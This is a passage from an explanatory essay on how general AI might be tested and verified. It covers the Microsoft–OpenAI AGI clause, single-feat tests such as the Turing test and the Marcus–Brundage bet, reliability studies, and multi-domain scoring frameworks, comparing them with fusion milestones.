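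The panel improved the answer to the fourth question but left the first three as they were, which is not enough. In the small economy described earlier, desk work makes up about 62% of all work by wages but only 40% by hours. Five experts could run the same tests on a system that beats people at all of the desk work and none of the manual work, and agree completely about what it can do. If three of them measured work by wages, they would conclude that the system outperforms people at most of it, while the two who measured by hours would conclude that it does not. The panel would verify AGI by three votes to two, but would reject it if someone who measures by hours replaced one of the three.

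These experts disagree about what "most" means. None of them is biased, so a more independent panel would not help. The parties to the contract should have defined the word. By leaving it undefined, they would have left the panel to decide who owns what, in a decision presented as a technical finding.

Judges apply vague standards, such as reasonable care, but they can consult many earlier cases, and a higher court can correct their mistakes. The AGI panel would have had no earlier cases to consult and, as far as the announcement shows, no court above it. It might also have ruled only once. The unpublished definition may have been precise enough to avoid these problems. In that case the panel could have done its job for the two companies, much as DOE's reviewers do, but everyone else would have had to take its verdict on trust.

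Under the published terms, the panel could verify a declaration of AGI only after OpenAI had made one. This suited the contract, because OpenAI had the incentive to declare AGI and Microsoft wanted protection against a false declaration. The public would also want to know if a company had built AGI without announcing it, and the panel was not set up to find that out.

Under the same agreement, Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI on its own, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. According to the announcement, which gives no number, these limits are well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. Computing power is another imperfect proxy for ability, but it can be counted, and two engineers with access to the same records should get similar totals.

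### Dates instead of a definition

The October agreement had already reduced how much depended on AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and cover models made after AGI. Its research rights would end by 2030 at the latest, whatever the panel decided. On 27 April 2026, six months after the panel's creation, the companies replaced the most important remaining AGI conditions.

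| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032 | through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | until AGI | ended |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap |

The new revenue payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and so does Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*.

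Foley's account suggests that the companies dropped the AGI clause for commercial reasons, not because they could not define AGI. OpenAI had already made deals to use or sell through Amazon's and Google's clouds, which were hard to reconcile with Microsoft's exclusive rights, and Microsoft was reducing its dependence on OpenAI by working with Anthropic, a competing developer. The companies might have rewritten the contract even if they had had a perfect test for AGI. They still needed a way to decide when the payments would stop, and they chose a year and a sum of money, which their accountants can check without a definition of intelligence. The payments therefore did not depend on whether general AI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, as was claimed in September 2026.

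## Single feats proposed as proof of general AI

Some people have tried to avoid defining AGI by naming a feat so demanding that only a general intelligence could manage it. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes one often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. If such a feat really required general ability, AGI would have a milestone as simple as scientific breakeven, and one witnessed trial would be enough to prove it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists more than a dozen proposed tests and notes that researchers have not generally accepted any of them.

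### What one success proves

One successful fusion shot proves that breakeven is possible. Generality means succeeding at many different tasks, and reliability means succeeding repeatedly at the same task, so a single success is weak evidence of either.

Suppose examiners draw tasks at random from a large pool, and a system succeeds at all of them. The table gives the system's lowest plausible success rate across the whole pool. A system with a lower rate would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding at every task drawn.

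| Successes in a row | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

After one success, the system might still fail at nine tenths of the pool.

A single feat can show more than this only if a narrow system couldn't achieve it. Suppose you give a new system a 10% chance of being general, and that a general system would certainly succeed at the feat. If you think a narrow system would have a 1% chance of success, seeing the feat should raise your estimate to 92%. If you think a narrow system would have a 50% chance, it should raise your estimate only to 18%. The difference comes entirely from how likely you think a narrow system is to succeed, and usually the only evidence that this chance is low is that nobody has built a narrow system for the job yet.

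Inferring general ability from a single feat works fairly well with people, because those who do well on one set of mental tasks tend to do well on others. An employer can therefore learn something from a degree in an unrelated subject. But someone would have to show that this also holds for machines. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that a machine with a good exam score can't necessarily do what a person with the same score can.

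### Chess, Go and a quiz show

For decades many people believed that playing chess well required something like human thought. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, examined some 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. Human players need judgement because they can examine so few positions, and observers had wrongly assumed that a machine would need it too.

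IBM's Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. *AGI Progress Report* notes that IBM promoted the system as suitable for "all sorts of applications in the world", but its later uses were much more modest. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Wright (2026), in *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won*, asks whether the same has now happened in mathematics.

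According to Mitchell, the term "artificial general intelligence" caught on partly as a reaction to Deep Blue. Some researchers thought their colleagues were training computers to master single games and forgetting about broad ability, so they wanted a name for the original goal.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that a language model that is mediocre at chess could still beat any human by downloading and running a chess program. Finding and using the right tool is arguably a more general skill than playing chess. Whether the model itself has won depends on whether the examiners count the chess program as part of the system.

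### Turing's imitation game

In the game that Alan Turing described in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, and the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place. The machine passes if interrogators misidentify the players as often as they did with the man. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the often-quoted figure of 70% after five minutes comes from Turing's separate prediction about machines around the year 2000 and is not the pass mark.

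In recent studies, the judge usually talks to a person and a machine and tries to pick out the person. If the machine imitated a person perfectly, judges would pick it half the time. In a study published in May 2026, they picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time, according to Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026). GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 also passed versions of the test, and *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish. AI has therefore met the milestone in this simpler form.

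Hardly anyone treats passing the Turing test as proof of general AI. *RogueAI* (2026) notes that models routinely pass in casual settings, yet few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense. GPT-4.5's 73% score suggests why. It is well above the 50% that a perfect imitation would get, so the judges were noticing differences between person and machine and drawing the wrong conclusion from them. The result also depends heavily on instructions. GPT-4.5 reached 73% when the researchers told it to adopt a persona. In an earlier study, GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in only 49.7% of games, against 66% for real people.

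Turing defended the game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* by arguing that questions and answers can cover almost any field of human activity. His sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. This is a good argument about what an interrogator could find out, but an actual interrogator may test much less. The Finnish judges, for example, had to complete only three rounds of questions before giving a verdict. The game can also reward a machine for hiding what it can do, since a computer that did a long sum instantly and correctly would reveal itself. In Turing's example, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and gives an answer that is 100 too low.

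### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed replacing Turing's imitation game with an employment test. AI passes if it can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and its progress toward passing is the fraction of those jobs it can do acceptably.

This test's main strength is that it is hardly a single feat. It covers the breadth it is meant to measure, so it requires no assumption about what narrow methods can't do. A thousand narrow programs might still pass it between them, unless the examiners insist on one system. The test is also close to the definition in OpenAI's charter, so it has the same problem of how to count jobs, and running it would take an enormous effort.

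Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a small test in which a researcher gave AI systems parts of one job. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked fine on the surface but had so many problems of style and fact that the researcher would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas, an AI browser, copied part of an article to a website but had trouble with the footnotes. Much stronger models have been released since, so these results are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. But the test sensibly counted a task as passed only if the researcher wanted to use the finished product.

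*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* cites analyses in which AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical occupation, despite high test scores. Some of those analyses date from 2023, and the fraction must be larger now. But AI is still far from passing the whole employment test, if only because so many people work with their hands, in cleaning, nursing or building.

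### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out a bet that they made on 30 December 2024. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of current AI methods, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks:

- follow a new film, with its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it
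- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
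- make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, as decided by judges both men accept. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, so the bet favours Brundage only if he is more than about 91% sure of winning. Both men agreed that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality, which is a weaker claim than proof.

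Under the proposal, ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to each task, using around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Over ten tasks, that is $10 million and nearly two years of work for one person. This is a lot of help, though probably much less than a team would need to build a new system for every task.

Six of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults or experts, and the other four are at the limit of what the most talented people can do. A system needs eight to pass, so it must manage at least two of those four, and nearly every human being would fail. The two men left out physical tasks, so a system could pass without being able to do even simple ones, such as making a sandwich. Passing would be impressive evidence of broad mental ability, but a system could have that ability and still fail.

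In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet, and the judges have not ruled. Some tasks look closer to completion than a count of zero suggests. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) cite a version of that work written for the proof-checking program Lean in *Humanity's First Exam*. The judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science, and whether people contributed more than the "little or no human involvement" that the bet allows. For the task of converting proofs, Marcus and Brundage later suggested a much clearer standard of 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

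People can find even their own criteria hard to apply. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By August the prediction seemed clearly wrong, but when Cotra (2026) scored it in *Hurtling through 2026*, the result was more ambiguous than expected.

### One system, several tests

The forecasting website Metaculus runs two questions about when general AI will arrive. Both require a single unified system to pass four tests.

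| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge or language | at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests what pronouns refer to | at least 90% on average, and 75% in every subject, on a broad set of exam questions |
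| Problem-solving | the level of the top quarter of students on the SAT mathematics exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams | at least 90% on interview-level programming problems, at the first attempt |
| Action | exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after at most 100 hours of play | assembling a detailed model car from written instructions |

The requirement for one system serves the same purpose as Wurzel and Hsu's single-shot rule for fusion records. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, counted three of the four weaker tests as met. But a different system had passed each one: GPT-4.5 the Turing test, GPT-3 the pronoun test and GPT-4 the SAT. GPT-4's SAT score also probably breaks the rule about training, because GPT-4 had learned from a large part of the public web, which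 contains far more than ten old SAT exams.

The criteria can also become outdated when they rely on someone else's contest, which may have no judge by the time a system is ready. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), a question about a chatbot contest, closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous".

In the harder question, the test is "adversarial", meaning that the judges try to expose the machine, and two hours gives them time to ask about many fields. This is a much better use of Turing's idea than a short chat. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the betting site Manifold, includes the criteria. Either a public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers that their system would pass can settle the question, and a small committee votes on disputes. Allowing the developers' word is a weakness because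 they have a strong interest in the answer.

In early December 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* estimated that the four conditions would be met by 15 April 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters. Some people doubt that meeting them would be enough to show general AI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a system unable to develop new abilities for itself could meet all four. Developers have known the conditions for years and could prepare for each.

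### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that sounds much harder to prepare for. A developer would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915 (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026). Nobody has announced that an AI has passed this test.

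Much of the groundwork for general relativity existed in 1911. Einstein had the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough region, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. That year, Einstein calculated that the Sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. The finished theory gives about 1.75 because it also includes the curvature of space. Examiners could therefore ask the system for this angle and check its derivation. An answer of 0.83 would show that it had only repeated the literature.

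The test is informative only if no later knowledge reaches the system, and keeping it out is difficult. A filter based on the date of writing would let through old works in new editions, with modern introductions and footnotes. For example, a widely used English translation of Einstein's 1911 paper appeared in 1923, in a book that also contains his full account of general relativity from 1916. Library catalogues can also give the wrong date for scanned books. Developers usually train a model further on examples of good answers, and if modern people or AI systems write these, they may pass on modern ways of thinking about space and time.

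The developers also know the answer, so they might train the system on more geometry than a physicist of 1911 would have read, or put a hint in the question. Even a small hint could give away most of the solution. In 1971 the mathematician David Lovelock proved that Einstein's equations are almost the only ones with a few particular properties, and much of Einstein's achievement lay in choosing those properties. A prompt that listed them would turn the problem into a search, which a narrow program might manage.

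Examiners could look for leaks by asking the trained system about the First World War or the eclipse of 1919. If its answers contained facts about either event, the test would be void. Even if they did not, the training texts could still include a few sentences about curved spacetime. The test would be more convincing if outsiders fixed the texts and prompts in advance and the results included every attempt, even the failures.

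A failure would be hard to interpret, because people had written far less by 1911 than today's models learn from, and the system might have failed for lack of training data. A clean success would rule out memorisation and show that an AI can do original theoretical physics. It would not show whether the AI could run an office, unless the two abilities go together in machines as they often do in people.

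### Tasks that nobody announces

IBM's engineers could build Deep Blue just for chess because they knew that the test would be chess. If examiners instead choose from a very wide range of tasks and keep the choice secret, developers can't prepare a shortcut for each one, and general ability becomes the practical way to pass. The coffee test is slightly unpredictable because the kitchen is unfamiliar, but a company could still train a robot on ten thousand kitchens. ARC-AGI-3 goes further by using a set of games that players meet for the first time without instructions.

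Secrecy and random choice also make the results easier to interpret. If examiners draw ten tasks at random, a system that can do half the tasks in the pool has about a 5% chance of succeeding at eight or more, while one that can do nine tenths has a 93% chance. Marcus and Brundage named their tasks three years before the deadline, so these odds don't apply to their bet.

The reply has limits. A random sample supports conclusions only about the pool it came from, so success on unfamiliar games is evidence only about such games. Someone also has to decide what belongs in the pool, which brings back the argument over what "general" means. Secret test questions can also leak. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within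 two years of the benchmarks' release, and that test questions have turned up in training data. They recommend evaluations that stay under strict access controls or get new questions every month.

A long examination of this kind, which would test many feats in a single event, could still serve as a milestone if outsiders fixed the pool of tasks, the sample size and the pass mark beforehand.

### Right once and right every time

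Besides the problem of variety, a system may succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The researchers began with questions that at least one of five leading models got wrong in mid-2026. For each question, they wrote a family of variants that changed names or layout but kept the task the same. Four people tried each original question, and the researchers dropped the family if fewer than three answered correctly. After checking the rest for ambiguities and other errors, they kept 136 families of four questions. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to estimate how a model would do with four tries at each question in a family, or 16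 tries in all.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |

All five models would have a perfect score if one success in 16 tries were enough, but they average 86% when every try must succeed. The stricter standard also widens small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29 points behind when all 16 had to succeed.

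The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is less erratic than this may suggest. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so its results rarely changed between tries. About 11 of the 544 questions account for almost all its failures. Repeating a question would rarely have exposed a weakness, but asking a slightly different one sometimes did. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from answers that changed between tries.

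People would not score 100% either. On the first question in each family, a single person was right 90.8% of the time. The researchers did not test anyone repeatedly, but we can estimate a range. If people made mistakes at random on each try, they would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time (0.908<sup>16</sup>). If they always gave the same answer to the same question, they would do so about 68% of the time (0.908<sup>4</sup>). All five models in the table scored above 68%, even though the researchers chose questions to trip up models and removed the ones people found hardest. So the results don't show that the best models are less reliable than people, and an occasional silly mistake doesn't disprove general ability.

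Visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where something was, made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. People did best on the visual questions and worst on logic and arithmetic, where the models did very well. Across 19 kinds of question, the accuracy of people and models had a correlation of −0.64, though the exact figure deserves little weight because the two groups answered partly different sets of questions. The pattern still casts doubt on the assumption behind many proposed feats, that a machine which can do what people find hard can also do what they find easy.

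### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the search for such a test is misguided because AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a proper milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt an explosion and because the bomb immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect AGI to have neither property.

AI Snake Oil divides definitions of AGI into three kinds. Some concern a system's effects on the world, as OpenAI's charter does. These effects depend on what people allow AI to do and how they reorganise their work, so AI Snake Oil calls testing a system's job performance in a laboratory a "category error". Other definitions concern what happens inside the system, such as whether it really understands or plans. Researchers can't observe these processes well, and a system can pass behavioural tests such as Turing's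 without them. The most common definitions use benchmark scores, which developers learn to raise without making the system correspondingly more useful. AI Snake Oil concludes that people can identify AGI only after they have seen what it did.

The essay supports its second point with the examples of electricity, computing and the internet, which took decades to spread through the economy. Businesses must develop products, train workers and change how they operate, and governments must change laws. A company's announcement that it has built AGI would therefore be, in the essay's words, "not an actionable event".

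Kapoor and Narayanan expect more of a milestone than fusion researchers do. The National Ignition Facility's shot in December 2022 didn't affect electricity bills, and nothing special happens to the plasma in a tokamak at breakeven, but breakeven is still a milestone that physicists can verify on the day it happens. Kapoor and Narayanan give good reasons to doubt that AGI will be a sudden turning point, but those reasons don't rule out setting a threshold of ability, even an arbitrary one, and checking when a system reaches it.

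The essay's own distinction between capability and power supports this. It defines capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly and treats it as an intrinsic property of an AI system, while power depends on what people let the system do. If that is right, examiners can measure capability before a system has changed anything. The essay's example is that AI can't replace a medical researcher unless society lets it experiment on people. But a doctor without a licence still has a doctor's skills, and examiners could assess an AI's plans for experiments without letting it carry them out. The RAND study similarly separates capability, deployment and the transformation of society. The claim about retrospect is convincing for the transformation of society but much less so for capability.

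Their objection to benchmarks is stronger. Developers can prepare their systems for current tests, and a laboratory can't reproduce all the mess of a real workplace. Unannounced tasks would make preparation harder. To see how a system handles real workplaces, employers could try it on a random sample of real jobs for a month, with people supervising. This would be slow and expensive, but much faster than waiting decades for the technology to spread.

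It is uncertain whether the spread will take decades. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and Narayanan, includes the case for a limit, which is that products such as self-driving cars have to learn from failures in real conditions, and many people won't want to be test subjects. This applies much better to driving than to programming or mathematics, where a system can practise on problems that a computer checks. Researchers surveyed in 2023 also expected a long delay. According to Sarma and colleagues, their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those dates moved a great deal between surveys, and changing the wording can shift such estimates by 10 to 15 years, so they show little more than what experts expected.

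In May 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan claimed that an announcement of AGI would have no consequences for businesses. This was too strong even then, because Microsoft's commercial rights still depended on the AGI clause in its contract with OpenAI.

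## Scoring general AI across many abilities

Success at a single task, such as making a pot of coffee, is weak evidence of breadth, so several groups of researchers want to test many abilities separately and compare each with what people can do. The result is a profile, which might show that a system is excellent at mathematics but can't remember yesterday's conversation. Using the profile as a milestone still requires deciding which people to compare the system with and how to turn ten or so results into a yes or no.

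### Ten domains and a total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of current AI methods, and Gary Marcus, a critic of them.

Hendrycks and colleagues based their list of abilities on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, on which most major intelligence tests for people are now based. Psychologists developed it by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. They treat each group as a broad ability, such as reasoning, which divides into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities to AI and gave each a maximum of ten points. They count a system with all 100 points as AGI.

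| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
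| Long-term memory storage | recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

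Within a domain, some abilities are worth more points than others. A system can earn four points for transcribing speech but only one for planning. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. Ten of the 30 added points came from seeing and hearing, on which GPT-4 scored zero, and none came from storing memories. It would therefore be rash to predict the year a system will reach 100 by extending a line through these two scores.

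A score of 100 also demands more than the definition's reference to a well-educated adult suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a degree. A typical graduate would probably lose points on calculus or musical rhythm, so most well-educated adults would score below 100.

The definition lists tasks but does not fix the test questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders to differ. Without fixed questions, developers have a harder time training systems to the test, but GPT-5's score of 57% also depends partly on the grader's judgment. It is unclear whether graders would agree on that score as closely as physicists agree on JET's best gain.

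"A Definition of AGI" deliberately excludes physical skills and economic value from its score. It uses a separate term, "replacement AI", for AI that does almost every job better and more cheaply than people. Having separate terms avoids the kind of dispute that the word "ignition" caused at the National Ignition Facility.

GPT-5's score of 57% dates from 2025. In *GPT-5*, Epoch AI has since ranked the model 71st of 242 on an index of general capability. GPT-5 scored 10% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and the best model has now reached 96%. The leading systems of late 2026 would surely beat 57%, but nobody appears to have published a score for them. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

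### Nine perfect domains and one zero

A system that is perfect in nine of the ten domains but can't store new memories would have an average score of 90% and a minimum of 0%. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same example, compare the condition to amnesia, and recommend publishing the score for every domain alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the average and the minimum as two cases of one formula. With domain scores s₁ to sₙ between 0 and 1, the generalised mean is

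$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The exponent p sets how much a strong domain can make up for a weak one. At p = 1, the overall score is the ordinary average, and a perfect score in one domain fully offsets a zero in another. As p falls, weak domains count for more, until only the weakest matters. Fourati proposes averaging the results over all values of p from −1 to 1.

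| Rule | Nine perfect, one zero | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 90% | 57% |
| p = 0.5 | 81% | 49% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's combined score | 38% | 23% |

(Fourati worked from domain scores that total 58%, and reports 24% for GPT-5.)

The table's one other difference from Fourati's results is GPT-5's geometric mean. He reports 16%, although a single zero score makes a geometric mean zero. He gets this figure because he replaces zeros with one millionth to keep the calculation from breaking down. With the scores above, replacing them with one thousandth would give 31%, and one trillionth would give 4%. The replacement hardly affects his combined score for GPT-5, which falls from 23% to 22% if zeros are left unchanged.

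The range of p matters more. A system that scores zero in one of ten domains can get at most 38% on Fourati's measure, however well it does in the others. If he had averaged over p from −2 to 1, the limit would be 25%. The score also rises sharply once the zero is gone. Raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0% to 30% would lift its simple average by three points, to 60%, and its score on Fourati's measure by 31 points, to 54%.

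In support of his measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its scores on ARC-AGI-2 (10% to 18%, depending on the version). But this compares only one model at one time, and a system without long-term memory could now score 96% on those puzzles and still score below 38% on his measure.

A system that scores 100% in every domain scores 100% under all these rules, so the choice of rule doesn't change what Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI. It does change how close a system seems to AGI, and it could determine whether a system passes if the pass mark were, say, 90%.

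Fusion's triple product also combines several quantities into one number, but physicists know which of them can stand in for one another. Wurzel and Hsu explain that a plasma with half the density and twice the confinement time has the same gain, whereas extra density can't simply replace temperature. Physicists can work this out from the plasma's energy balance and check it by measuring the gain. In the best shots at the National Ignition Facility, the triple product fell even as the energy yield rose, because the fuel burned so intensely that it flew apart sooner. Wurzel and Hsu saw this and stopped using the triple product for later shots.

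AI researchers have no equivalent of fusion's measured gain against which to check an average score across ten domains. Success at real work is the obvious check, but different work needs different abilities. Remembering last week matters much more for managing a building project than for translating a single page. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) accounts for these differences with eight abilities and a statistical model that gives most influence to the weakest ability a task requires. Two Gemini 3 models were strongest overall, but the systems had similar strengths and weaknesses. They were good at factual memory, language and social understanding, and weaker at planning actions and at object permanence, the knowledge that things continue to exist when out of sight.

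### Percentiles in place of a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a Google DeepMind framework with no total score. Of its ten faculties, eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

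Examiners would test each faculty with private questions in several formats and have an outside party audit the questions and results. They would give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of those adults it outperforms, with a range of uncertainty.

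Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) also used percentiles. It rated systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do, and named stages on the way to superhuman ability. It did not supply the tests or the human data needed to place a system at a stage, and the new framework is a plan for producing both. The new framework also uses a different comparison group from the 2023 paper, which compared systems with adults who already had the relevant skill.

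Burnell and colleagues say a system above the human median in all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real-world settings. Most people would not meet that standard. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, about one person in eleven would be. A system that passed would have a more even profile than most people. The framework doesn't give a total score, but anyone who uses this standard as a pass mark is applying the minimum rule, because a single weak faculty would be enough to fail a system.

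The two frameworks differ on what counts as part of the system. An assistant might, for example, save every conversation to a file and search it later. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they hide the lack of a real memory and may fail when a job takes weeks. Burnell and colleagues focus on what a system can do, not how it does it, and would test the assistant together with its built-in tools. The same assistant could therefore get very different memory scores under the two frameworks.

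Burnell and colleagues have the better rule for judging a product, since its users also get the tools. But they recognize that if a system looks up a historical date online, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They would decide such cases test by test and give human test-takers the same tools. Fusion has the same problem of where to draw the system boundary, and a published score is hard to interpret unless the examiners say where they drew it.

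*A Definition of AGI* makes speed a tenth of the score, while Burnell and colleagues would report it separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

The profiles in the Google DeepMind paper describe three hypothetical systems. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 contest for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the areas where existing tests were weakest. They promised to name the winners by 1 June. The framework is well designed, but no profile of a real system seems to have appeared by early December.

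The percentile rule measures whether a system does as well as people, not whether it gives the same answers. *CogGym* (2026) tests how closely the answers match by running 50 language models through 258 experiments on human common sense. On written experiments, the best models accounted for 59% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 93% for the agreement between two halves of the human group. A machine could reason better than everyone and still score badly on *CogGym*, because it would not share people's mistakes. *CogGym* is useful for predicting where machines will surprise us, but it would be a poor test for AGI.

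### Minimal AGI and the search for gaps

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote its new framework, accepts that no list of tests can be complete. "There is no one thing that would do it", he says in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He would first want a system to pass a broad set of tests. He would then ask people to look for a mental task that people can typically do and the system can't. If they tried hard and found none, he would conclude that the system was probably AGI.

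The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes a stricter version, in which the teams search for months with access to every detail of the system. The article reports on Legg's interview in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), an episode of Google DeepMind: The Podcast. Legg distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the mental tasks most people typically do, from full AGI, which can also match the greatest human achievements, such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

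This separation is helpful because nearly everybody would fail a milestone that requires writing a symphony. The bet between Marcus and Brundage had the same problem.

The search for gaps is the best part of Legg's proposal because, unlike the Harwell team before the ZETA announcement, his teams would have the job of proving the claim wrong. But he would need to specify how many people search, how long they have, and how large a gap counts as a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra kept failing a few of the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues set, and Legg's test, read strictly, would fail it for missing even one. People have blind spots too, as optical illusions show, so a fair test would have to allow a machine a few.

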